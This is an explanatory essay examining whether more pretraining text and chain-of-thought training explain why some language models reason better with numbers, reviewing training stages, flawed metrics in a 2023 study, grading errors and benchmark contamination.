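# Do chain-of-thought training and large pretraining corpora explain why some language models are better at numerical reasoning?

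## What numerical reasoning is and how models are trained for it

A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. Numerical reasoning means reading, comparing and calculating with numbers correctly, and using them to solve problems stated in words. Arithmetic is the narrower skill of calculating with given numbers, such as 23 × 18. Language models differ a good deal in numerical reasoning, and a common explanation is that the better models learned from more text and that their developers trained them on solutions with the steps written out.

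### Levels of numerical reasoning

*Exploring the Numerical Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Akhtar, Shankarampeta and colleagues, 2023), which proposed the two-part explanation, divides numerical reasoning into four levels. The lowest is representation, which means recognizing that "two" and "2" are the same number, or that 20-06-2003 and June 20, 2003 are the same date. The second is number sense, which covers comparing and estimating, such as recognizing that a 138-minute film is longer than 120 minutes and can be described as "about two hours" long. The third is manipulation, which is mostly calculation, such as working out that a film that cost $137 million and took in $245.4 million made a profit of $108.4 million. The highest level is word problems that take several steps, where much of the work is deciding which numbers to combine and in what order.

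GSM8K, a standard source of such problems, contains 8,500 grade-school problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues commissioned from human writers for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). One goes roughly like this: Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, and sixteen people share them equally. How many does each person get?

A model that can handle the higher levels often fails at the lower ones. In *Exposing Numeracy Gaps*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o long tables of weather records with multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score 12.5%. The model scored 64.2% on questions that called for a comparison, such as which date had the highest pressure among days with little cloud. Its score fell to 15.4% when it only had to find an entry, such as the first date the dew point fell below a given figure. This is odd, because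 finding the highest pressure would seem to involve finding entries too.

Newer models are uneven as well. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, all of which now have successors. On small isolated tasks, such as comparing two numbers or converting a fraction, Gemini 3 at its lowest thinking setting got 92.5% right, Claude 82.2% and GPT-5.4 76.6%. On grade-school word problems with the numbers swapped for new ones, the order reversed, with GPT-5.4 at 96.8%, Claude at 75.7% and Gemini at 26.4%. Gemini's score looks suspiciously low given how well it did on the isolated tasks, and it rose to 78.2% when Ni let the model think at length, so the result partly reflects how the model was answering. Still, a claim that one model is better than another at numerical reasoning is vague unless it specifies the level, such as isolated tasks or word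 problems.

### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released the data for every stage, which most developers don't do.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. It adjusts the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its predictions) to make the actual next token more probable at each point in a huge pretraining corpus. Olmo 3's corpus contained 5.9 trillion tokens, of which about 76% came from web pages, 14% from academic documents, 7% from code and 2.6% from web pages about mathematics, with small amounts from other sources. Other developers use different mixes. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares four open corpora in which the share of mathematics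 ranges from 0 to 3.4% and the share of code from 0 to 12%.

This text isn't arranged as lessons, so the problem about Beth's cookies might appear with a full solution on a homework site, as a lone "6" in an answer key, or with an advertisement below it and no answer. Training on this text produces a base model, which continues text but isn't specifically trained to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar.

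*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes mid-training as a stage in which the model still predicts the next token, but on a smaller, selected mixture of text. The mixture includes question-and-answer pairs, short and long worked solutions, instructions, and enough general text to keep the model from losing what it had already learned. Olmo 3's mixture came to 100 billion tokens. About 19% of it was synthetic mathematics, which other language models had written or rewritten. About 8% was thinking traces, which are long records of a model working through a problem, and 6% was instructions with answers. For one of the mathematics sets, the developers generated 100 similar problems, with solutions, for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a harder benchmark than GSM8K.

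The term "base model" has become ambiguous. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the GSM8K training problems among the mid-training data of the earlier OLMo 2, so that model had practiced the kind of problem GSM8K tests before any instruction tuning. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed mid-training text that matched any part of their benchmarks, including training questions. Such practice matters. When they trained on one 100-billion-token mixture with and without its thinking traces and instructions, keeping the total number of tokens constant, the average on mathematics benchmarks was 48.7 with them and 43.1 without. Because they removed both kinds of data together, it is unclear how much of the difference came from the traces.

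Instruction tuning turns a program that continues text into one that answers. The data are requests paired with good answers, and whoever prepares them has to decide what a good answer to Beth's problem looks like. It can be bare:

> 6

Or it can show the work:

> Four batches of 2 dozen make 4 × 2 = 8 dozen. A dozen is 12, so that is 8 × 12 = 96 cookies. Sixteen people share them, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6. The answer is 6.

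The intermediate steps are a chain of thought (CoT), and training a model on examples that contain them is CoT training. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with six billion parameters on GSM8K, once with worked solutions and once with only the final answers. It solved 20.6% of the test problems with the first kind of training and 5.2% with the second. That is a large difference, but the two trained models differed in more than their training data. Only the first wrote out steps at test time, and those steps included annotations that triggered a calculator for each calculation. A bare answer presumably has no place for such annotations.

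CoT prompting differs from CoT training in that it doesn't change the model. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) shows that when the prompt includes a few worked examples, a sufficiently large model will write steps for the new problem too. A high score under CoT prompting is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the model had CoT training.

CoT training data has grown a great deal since GSM8K, which had 7,500 training problems. Olmo 3 Think is a reasoning model, meaning that it was trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Its 7-billion-parameter version was fine-tuned on about 2.27 million examples. About 753,000 of these came from a single mathematics collection, which repeats each problem sixteen times and uses thinking traces from another model, QwQ-32B.

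Olmo 3 also comes in an ordinary version, Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long trace. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the environmental impact of developing Olmo 3, reports that both versions were fine-tuned on thinking traces, because this stage improved the ordinary model's mathematics and code without making its answers longer. A model that gives short answers may therefore still have had CoT training.

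Many developers then add preference tuning, on pairs of a better and a worse answer, before the last stage, which is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Here the data go back to being bare: Beth's problem, plus the number 6 for the checker. The model writes a group of attempts. A program compares each final answer with the reference and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the Olmo 3 recipe, attempt *i* in a group of *G* then gets an "advantage", its own reward minus the group's average:

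*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*_G) / *G*

If two of eight attempts arrive at 6, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so the developers drop such groups. The model writes the steps itself, without being given a worked solution, and a muddled chain that happens to reach 6 earns the same reward as a sound one.

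The gains at this stage can be large. After fine-tuning on thinking traces, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think scored 66.2% on AIME 2025, a hard contest for American high-school students. Preference tuning raised its score to 70.7%, reinforcement learning to 72.5%, and a longer run of reinforcement learning to 78.1%.

### The explanation as an argument

Call the better model A and the worse one B. The explanation is that A beats B at numerical reasoning because A learned from more text and had CoT training. For that to be right, six premises have to hold:

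1. A and B differ in the skill itself, and not only in their scores.
2. More pretraining text improves numerical reasoning.
3. A trained on more text than B did.
4. CoT training improves numerical reasoning.
5. A had CoT training and B did not.
6. Nothing else that differs between A and B accounts for the gap.

Researchers can, at least in principle, determine by experiment whether more text or CoT training improves numerical reasoning. They would train two copies of a model that differ in one respect and compare the results. Finding out how A and B were actually trained requires the developers' records, and outsiders can only guess when those records are private.

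For recent models, Premise 5 usually won't have a simple yes-or-no answer. Olmo 3 Instruct was trained on thinking traces in both mid-training and fine-tuning, though it isn't considered a reasoning model. It is more useful to ask how much CoT training each model had, what kind, and at which stage. Comparing a reasoning model with its base model doesn't isolate the effect of CoT training either, if the base model's mid-training already included worked solutions.

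Premise 6 seems to me too easily granted in most comparisons, and the argument depends on it most. Two finished models from different developers will probably differ in parameter count, corpus content, reinforcement learning and how they split numbers into tokens. Any of these differences could be a confounder, meaning that it could produce the same gap. The size of the effect matters too. If CoT training adds five points and A leads by thirty, the first five premises can all be true while most of the lead remains unexplained.

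One part of the explanation can also be wrong while the other is right. If A and B turn out to have trained on the same amount of text, the amount of text can't explain why one is better at numerical reasoning, but CoT training still might.

### Causes of skill and explanations of gaps

A training method can improve numerical reasoning without explaining why one model is better at it than another. Suppose CoT training adds 15 points to any model's score, and models A and B, which both had the same CoT training, score 80 and 60. Without it, they would score 65 and 45. CoT training improves both models' numerical reasoning in this example, but it explains none of the 20-point gap between them, which is perhaps due to A's corpus having more mathematics in it.

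Something similar happens with real models, where the amount of text is X. Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo 3 7B with Apertus 8B, another fully open model of about the same size. Apertus had trained on 15 trillion tokens and averaged 29.3 on their mathematics benchmarks. Olmo 3 had trained on 6 trillion by the end of mid-training and averaged 59.8. More text may well have helped Apertus, which might have scored even lower with 6 trillion tokens. But the amount of text can't be why Olmo 3 is ahead, because Olmo 3 trained on less.

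Olmo 3 seems to have gained its lead during mid-training. At the end of pretraining, after 5.9 trillion tokens, it scored 23.5, below the finished Apertus. Mid-training added the other 36 points while increasing the token count by less than 2%. Most of that gain came from the content of the text, though some might in theory come from the smaller and smaller parameter updates made at this stage. When the developers tried a 100-billion-token mixture without mathematics, code or thinking traces, the model scored only 27.5, against 57.3 with the final mixture in the same comparison. Because the trial removed all three at once, it is harder to tell which of them produced the gain.

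## The 2023 study that proposed the explanation

Ettinger and colleagues could trace Olmo 3's lead to mid-training because they had trained the model themselves and tested it after each stage. Akhtar and colleagues had much weaker evidence when they proposed the explanation, because they had only test results from ten finished models, which differed in size, design and training data all at once.

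### The test

Every item in the study is a table with a statement about it, and the model has to decide whether the table supports or contradicts the statement. For example, the statement that the film *Hulk* made a profit of $108.4 million is true. Akhtar and colleagues altered the statements automatically and called the altered versions probes. Some changes keep the right answer the same, such as rewriting a tennis player's height of 1.85 meters as 185 centimeters. Others reverse it, such as changing the film's profit to $120.9 million, which is close but false. For a smaller set of probes, they swapped cells in the table instead of altering the statement.

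The alterations are there because a model can get a true-or-false question right without doing any arithmetic. If statements with a minus sign happen to be false more often in the training data, a model can learn to answer "false" whenever a minus sign appears. It may then answer incorrectly when "−3" is changed to "minus 3", even though the meaning is the same.

Of the study's roughly 288,000 probes, more than 166,000 tested whether a model treats "two" and "2" as the same number, while 8,082 tested arithmetic and only 238 were word problems.

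Four of the ten models specialized in numbers: LUNA, which encodes a whole number as a single token, and NT5, PASTA and ReasTAP, which had extra training on numerical or table questions. Three others, TAPAS, TAPEX and DeBERTa, were grouped as models for reasoning about tables. The remaining three were large general models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 and FlanT5. Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned the first seven on original statements from the training sets, but only prompted the large models, with either two examples or none. So only the smaller models were trained on this specific task, a difference unrelated to corpus size or CoT.

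No model was best at everything, but Akhtar and colleagues judged that FlanT5 and GPT-3.5 did well overall. In the abstract, they say GPT-3.5 has strong skills when the prompt includes examples, but in the results section they say this of prompts without examples.

With two examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5's result fell by 60.22% on word problems but by only about 16.7% on average elsewhere. In a few sentences of explanation, Akhtar and colleagues wrote that this "can be related to" the models' pretraining data and "training on chain-of-thought reasoning tasks". In support, they said that GPT-3.5 had trained on more than 300 terabytes of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and DeBERTa on only 78 gigabytes. They didn't train a model on more or less text, or with and without worked solutions, so the study didn't test either cause. Their wording was cautious, though, and explaining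 the results wasn't the study's main purpose.

### What the percentages measure

The main results are relative changes in accuracy from the original statements to the probes:

change = (accuracy on probes − accuracy on originals) / accuracy on originals × 100

This measures stability, so a model that gets 50% right on both sets has a change of zero, as does a model that gets 95% right on both. It also favors models that start with low accuracy. The most striking result is FlanT5's +265.07% on arithmetic probes without examples in the prompt, which the appendix shows was a rise in accuracy from 22.4% to 81.1%. A model that started at 90% could gain only about 11% by getting every probe right.

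The metric can also rank a less accurate result above a more accurate one. On probes that rewrite a number in the other form and make the statement false, GPT-3.5's change is +44.71% without examples and −37.78% with them. But GPT-3.5 was more accurate on average with examples (73.7%, from 90.6% on the originals and 56.8% on the probes) than without them (63.7%, from 54.1% and 73.4%).

FlanT5's starting point of 22.4% is strange, since guessing on a true-or-false question should score about 50%. The likeliest reason is that FlanT5 mostly answered "false" whatever the statement was. There is a simple way to check for this. Suppose a model ignores the content and answers "true" to a share *q* of the statements, and suppose that a share *t* of the originals is true. After flipping, a share 1 − *t* is true. The accuracies are then:

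- on the originals, *qt* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *t*)
- on the flipped probes, *q*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *q*)*t*

These add up to exactly 1 for any *q* and *t*. So if a model's two accuracies add up to about 100%, it is doing no better than a model that can't tell true statements from false ones. TAPEX, an extreme case, got 95.9% of the original arithmetic statements right and 4.3% of the flipped ones, which is what a model would get by always answering "true" if about 96% of the originals were true.

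Here are the arithmetic results for some of the models, with that average added:

| Model and prompt | Originals (%) | Flipped probes (%) | Published change (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5, no examples | 22.4 | 81.1 | +265.07 | 51.8 |
| FlanT5, two examples | 78.9 | 22.5 | −71.53 | 50.7 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 85.5 | 89.5 | +4.87 | 87.5 |
| GPT-3.5, two examples | 89.5 | 35.5 | −60.34 | 62.5 |
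| PaLM 2, no examples | 81.5 | 28.5 | −64.98 | 55.0 |
| PaLM 2, two examples | 83.5 | 27.0 | −67.67 | 55.3 |
| NT5, fine-tuned | 58.8 | 42.9 | −27.10 | 50.9 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 58.0 | 43.5 | −24.96 | 50.8 |

FlanT5 has both the best and the worst change in the table, and its accuracy was close to chance in both cases. If about 96% of the originals were true, its accuracies are consistent with a model that answered "true" roughly a fifth of the time without examples and four-fifths of the time with two examples in the prompt. The examples seem to have changed its usual answer from "false" to "true" without improving its arithmetic.

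FlanT5 did better than chance on some probes. For instance, it averaged about 69% without examples when the probes changed a unit or got a conversion wrong. But one would expect training on worked solutions to help most with arithmetic.

### How well the explanation fits the results

GPT-3.5 had the same pretraining corpus, and the same CoT training if it had any, when it scored +4.87 and when it scored −60.34. The difference of 65 percentage points therefore came from the prompt alone, and it is larger than most of the gaps between models on arithmetic. This doesn't refute the explanation, because training might affect how a model responds to examples.

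PaLM 2 fits poorly with the part of the explanation about large corpora. It is a large model trained on a large corpus, yet its accuracy on arithmetic fell by about two-thirds in both settings. Akhtar and colleagues give no information about PaLM 2's CoT training, so too little of it could explain the drop, but FlanT5, which did have CoT training, was no better.

DeBERTa is a worse problem because Akhtar and colleagues chose it as their example of a model with little data. Averaging GPT-3.5's published changes over everything except word problems gives about −17% with two examples, close to the −16.7% they set out to explain. The same average for DeBERTa is about −9%, so by the study's own measure, DeBERTa, with 78 gigabytes of training data, was more stable than GPT-3.5.

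GPT-3.5 was probably still the better model. Its actual accuracy on those same probes averages 67%, compared with 52% for DeBERTa. Its 87.5% on arithmetic without examples is also much higher than every other result above. So there is a lead to explain, though it belongs to GPT-3.5 more than to large models or CoT-trained models in general.

On word problems, some of the smaller models did better than the large ones. TAPAS's accuracy rose by 63.37%, from 54.6% to 89.2%, and LUNA's rose by 41.41%, while every large model's accuracy fell. LUNA's gain means little, since its two accuracies average 47%. TAPAS's average about 72%, compared with 65% for GPT-3.5 and 51% for FlanT5, both with two examples. TAPAS thus beat much larger models, though it had been trained on the original statements, and with 238 probes the margin of error on each accuracy is several points.

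The best published result on word problems, ReasTAP's +116.17%, looks like a mistake. In the appendix, ReasTAP's accuracy on these problems falls from 95.9% to 3.4%. Its accuracy on units of measurement rises from 31.1% to 67.2%, which would produce the +116.17%, so one of the two tables presumably has misaligned rows. Some other entries also differ between the tables, so small differences in this study are weak evidence.

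### How much text GPT-3.5 trained on

The figure of 300 terabytes is hard to believe. OpenAI published the numbers for GPT-3, the previous model, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The developers downloaded 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl and kept 570 gigabytes after filtering, or about 400 billion tokens. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in total, 60% of them from Common Crawl, so its training used less than half of the filtered text.

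Three hundred terabytes would be more than six times the size of the unfiltered download and more than 500 times what was left after filtering. At the same ratio of tokens to bytes, it would be about 210 trillion tokens, some 35 times the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3. Someone may have miswritten 300 billion tokens as 300 terabytes, but this is a guess.

GPT-3.5 could have trained on more data than GPT-3 did. In its public list of models, OpenAI described the series only as trained on "a blend of text and code from before Q4 2021", as quoted in Scrapbox's *GPT-3.5*, without giving the amount of data. The name also covers several models, and Akhtar and colleagues don't specify which they tested. A copy of the list at scuttle.klotz.me has four, from code-davinci-002, a base model for code completion, to gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a chat model built on the earlier ones.

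The word "code" in that description is also a reason for caution. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates the makeup of training data from a model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. For GPT-3.5, the estimate is 62.6% code and 27.3% web text. This describes the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. But if the estimate is even roughly right for the training text, GPT-3.5 and DeBERTa differed in the kind of text they learned from as well as the amount, and the explanation would need to separate the effects of the two.

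The third premise, that the better model trained on more text, is very likely true of GPT-3.5 and DeBERTa. GPT-3's filtered web pages alone came to several times DeBERTa's 78 gigabytes. The size of the difference is unknown, and nothing in the study connects the difference to the scores.

The fifth premise, that GPT-3.5 had CoT training, has weaker support. Akhtar and colleagues cite the 2022 paper on CoT prompting, but prompting involves no training, so that paper can't support the premise. OpenAI's description doesn't mention CoT training either. GPT-3.5 may well have been trained on worked solutions, since its corpus and later tuning were private, but the study offers no evidence that it was.

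### NT5 and FlanT5

The most useful comparison in the study is between NT5 and FlanT5. Both started from Google's T5 and had roughly the same pretraining, so the amount of pretraining text can't be the main reason for any gap between them. Akhtar and colleagues note that FlanT5 had instruction tuning and that it "outperforms NT5 in many probing categories". Here, too, the result depends on the prompt. FlanT5 has the better change in 9 of the 16 rows of results when the prompt has no examples, but NT5 has the better change in 10 of them when it has two.

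Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *NT5?!*, tried to teach numerical reasoning to a very small model, T5-Small, which has 60 million parameters. They trained it on almost a million synthetic number questions, more than two million synthetic questions in textual form, and an ordinary reading-comprehension set. Then they fine-tuned it on DROP, a benchmark of 96,000 questions about short passages. Most of the questions call for arithmetic, and the model has to give the answer alone, such as 4300000 for a question about how far a painting's price exceeded its estimate.

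On DROP's number questions, T5-Small had an F1 score of 31.8 after training on DROP alone and 70.4 after the full program (F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words but none when the number is wrong). Most of the gain came when Yang and colleagues added the textual questions, which raised the score from 41.4 to 63.2. Their experiment is better evidence about causes than anything in the 2023 study because they trained the same starting model in different ways. It shows that practice on numerical questions can produce a large improvement without worked steps or a larger model.

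FlanT5's tuning was much broader than NT5's. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalog of language models, lists 1,836 tasks from four collections, one of them made up of chain-of-thought data. Google Research's *The Flan Collection* describes a mixture of earlier instruction-tuning sets with new dialog, program-writing and complex reasoning tasks. So FlanT5 had chain-of-thought training, while NT5 had none, as far as its published description shows.

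If FlanT5 is better, CoT training is only one possible reason. Its training on other tasks could also explain the difference, as could the fact that NT5 was fine-tuned on the original statements while FlanT5 was prompted. The models may also have differed greatly in size. FlanT5 comes in five sizes, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and Akhtar and colleagues don't say which they used. (The paper they cite for it is about a different, sparse version of the model.) The smallest FlanT5 is about as big as NT5, and the largest is more than 180 times bigger.

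Model size alone can make a large difference. Yang and colleagues found that T5-Base scored 11 points higher on DROP than T5-Small, the next size down, before any of the special training. If the study used one of the larger FlanT5 models, that model could have beaten NT5 without learning anything from worked solutions.

A better comparison would test one model, at one size, before and after the tuning. Chung et al. (2024) did this with the 540-billion-parameter PaLM in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* and found an average gain of 9.4% across their benchmarks. That comparison still tests the whole Flan mixture. To isolate the effect of CoT training, one would also have to tune the model on the same mixture without the worked solutions.

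A later study makes it less likely that Akhtar and colleagues just picked too small a FlanT5. In *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task*, Mahendra, Spina and colleagues (2025) gave 49 models a similar test with a third possible answer, for statements that the text neither supports nor contradicts. On arithmetic, the 11-billion-parameter FlanT5 got 44.0% right, while always choosing the most common answer would have scored 42%. DeBERTa-v3, a small model fine-tuned on this type of task, got 45.1%. On comparing quantities, FlanT5 got 80.1% and DeBERTa-v3 got 79.5%.

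Mahendra and colleagues didn't ask the models to write out any steps, so FlanT5 may have had a skill it couldn't use in the test. The result does suggest that neither CoT training nor 11 billion parameters gave FlanT5 an advantage in arithmetic when it had to answer directly.

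## Whether a higher score means better numerical reasoning

The 2023 study measured changes in accuracy, which can rank a less accurate model higher. Comparing accuracy directly avoids this problem, but a model can still score higher because of luck, the way a program grades its answers, or test questions in its training data. If one of these produced the gap between A and B, Premise 1 is false, and there is no difference in skill for CoT training or a large corpus to explain.

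### Sampling error and grading

A benchmark is only a sample of the questions one could ask. If a model gets a share *s* of *n* questions right, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way. The margin on the difference between two such models is about 3 points if their errors are unrelated. It is usually smaller, because both models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose model A alone solves 8% of the questions and model B alone solves 6%. A's lead of 2 points then has a margin of about 2 points, so it could barely be distinguished from chance.

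A model may also solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. For this reason, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K question in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*. They found that scores based on one sampled answer per question change from run to run.

Grading can cause much larger errors than either of these. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested DeepSeekMath 7B, a model specialized in mathematics, on GSM8K with two prompts, and it scored 18.7% with one and 76.0% with the other. The prompts contained different examples and presented the final answer differently, and the grading program could mark a correct answer wrong if it didn't follow the examples' format. This probably explains most of the 57-point difference. With the first prompt, DeepSeekMath ranked below Llama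 2 13B, a general model that scored 23.6%.

A widely used grading program can be wrong for a long time. While preparing *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions through one such program, which marked only about 70% of them correct. They worked with its developers to fix the error, and they warn that some MATH scores from before late August 2025 may be wrong.

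### Fresh problems in the style of GSM8K

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so later models may have been trained on its test questions or close copies of them, which is called contamination. To find out how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues paid people to write GSM1k, a new test of 1,205 problems. In one problem, a man buys six shares at $40 each, and the model has to find the price at which he should sell them to make $24.

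The comparison is fair only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones with the same number of steps, without help from a language model. They produced 2,108 problems. Other people then solved each one without seeing the answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any problem where the solver's answer differed from the writer's. After a further audit, they discarded more problems so that the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's.

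GSM1k seems to match GSM8K well. When 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a set of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. Another 14 people solved slightly more GSM1k problems than GSM8K problems in 15 minutes (4.36 against 4.07), so GSM1k may be a little easier. Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-2, which is older than GSM8K, did about equally well on both, but this is weak evidence because the largest GPT-2 solved less than 1% of either.

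Here are some of the results. The last column gives the change when Zhang and colleagues used their second prompt:

| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Change (points) | Change, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | −4.4 | +0.5 |
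| Mistral 7B | 39.1 | 36.4 | −2.7 | −1.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.7 | 80.6 | −1.1 | +3.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 | +0.6 |

Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern less strongly. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini mostly did about as well on both tests.

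The evidence for a drop is weaker for single models than for families. With the first prompt, 17 of the 63 models had drops that were statistically significant at the 5% level, when one or two would be expected by chance. (The paper's p-values are half as large as they should be for the two-tailed test it describes.) Among Mistral's own models, only Mistral Medium's drop is significant on its own. The evidence against the family is that nearly all of its models dropped at least a little.

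A drop of this size can reverse a ranking. Math-Shepherd, a small model trained for mathematics, beat the ten times larger Llama 3 70B by 0.9 points on GSM8K but lost to it by 5.2 points on GSM1k. Someone who saw only the GSM8K scores might look for what in Math-Shepherd's training made it slightly better at word problems, when it was worse. But no model dropped by more than about 8 points, so contamination is unlikely to explain a lead of 20 or 30 points among models of that generation.

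Leaked questions may not be the only cause of the drops. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test set, which tends to be higher if the model has trained on that text. Models that assigned the text a higher probability also tended to drop more, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd dropped a great deal without assigning the text an especially high probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability but dropped little, and their published training data contained a few GSM8K questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training problems similar to GSM8K's, or chose which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score.

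A steady score also doesn't prove that a model never saw the questions. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and the company probably didn't remove the test questions from the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it's more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even if it has also seen the test. GSM1k also can't detect training on the test task, meaning practice on many similar problems, because that would raise both scores.

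### Leaked questions and later training

Experimenters can also leak test questions on purpose and compare the model with a clean copy. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained two copies of each of four base models, which had 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on another 25 billion tokens. One copy's text included the GSM8K test set five times, all within the first 2 billion tokens. In the one model they tracked throughout, the contaminated copy's score jumped when it saw the questions, then fell back to the clean copy's level as training went on.

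The leak still affected scores after its effect seemed to have worn off. When Kocyigit and Yildirim next trained both copies on GSM8K's ordinary training problems, the contaminated copies moved ahead again, by about 2 to 4 points in nearly every case. The contaminated copies led only on GSM8K after fine-tuning on worked solutions, but after reinforcement learning they also had a smaller lead on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems.

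Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into general skill. That may be right, but GSM-Plus is made from GSM8K, so remembering the original problems might help there too. They also suspect the contaminated copies benefited from seeing the test's exact prompt format. A lead of 2 points on 1,319 questions is within the margin of error for a single pair of models, so the result depends on the pattern recurring across models.

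Schaeffer and colleagues studied much heavier contamination in much smaller models. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on corpora containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With up to about ten copies, the models solved almost no problems, but with around 100, their scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to roughly zero at every contamination level they reported, including 100 and 316 copies. The models had memorized solutions without learning any mathematics they could use on other problems.

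These models were too small to solve MATH problems without memorizing the solutions, so the experiment is a poor guide to what happens when a capable model sees a test question a few times. It does show that the effect of later training depends on the amount of contamination. Fine-tuning on MATH's training problems improved the models' predictions of the test solutions when the corpus had contained fewer than ten copies of them, and made the predictions worse when it had contained more. Schaeffer and colleagues think that the heavily contaminated models learned something general from the fine-tuning but forgot some of what they had memorized.

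Leaked test questions can have no visible effect after pretraining and still add a few points once the developer fine-tunes the model, so finding no sign of a leak in the base model isn't enough when comparing A and B. If A had more fine-tuning on worked solutions than B, some of A's lead could come from leaked questions that raised its score only after fine-tuning. That would look just like a benefit of CoT training.

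### Changed names and numbers

An easier way to check for memorization is to change the details of existing problems. For example, Beth's cookies could become Omar's, with five batches instead of four and fifteen people instead of sixteen. The method stays the same, but the answer is now 8. A model that can solve the original by reasoning should be able to solve this version too.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models, found that accuracy consistently fell on the new versions, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

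Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the models. Fifty versions of one problem aren't independent of each other, so they used a statistical model that lets each template have its own difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 models then had a significant change in accuracy. After they corrected for running 20 tests, only Microsoft's small Phi-2 did, falling from 60.0% on the originals to 39.7% on the new versions.

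The other models may also have had a real drop. Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, by about 5 points on average across all 20, and a test with only 100 original problems can easily miss a real drop of that size. But all the models were tested on the same 100 problems, so if those happened to be easier than the new versions, accuracy would fall in nearly every model for that reason.

The originals were probably easier, because Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions contained larger numbers. When they accounted for the size of the numbers, the drop remained significant in only four of the eight models.

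They then gave the eight models other prompts, and the models turned out to have different problems:

- Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program and let the computer do the calculation, which suggests that its weakness was arithmetic.
- Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when the prompt had it list the given quantities first. It may have been losing track of which number belonged to what.
- Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral dropped only with the original prompt, and the size of the numbers had little to do with it. Długosz and colleagues think these two relied on patterns from their training data.
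- Llama 3 8B often gave no answer at all when the prompt asked for a different format. Its accuracy on the original problems fell from 55% to 21% with one such prompt and to 16% with another.

Długosz and colleagues acknowledge that these diagnoses are guesses based on the models' behavior. Still, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B show how hard it can be to say which model is better. Phi-2 leads by 5 points on the original problems and trails by almost 8 on the new versions. When both models write programs to solve the new versions, Phi-2 leads again, by more than 11 points. Phi-2 seems to be better than Llama 3 8B at working out which calculations a problem needs, but worse at doing them.

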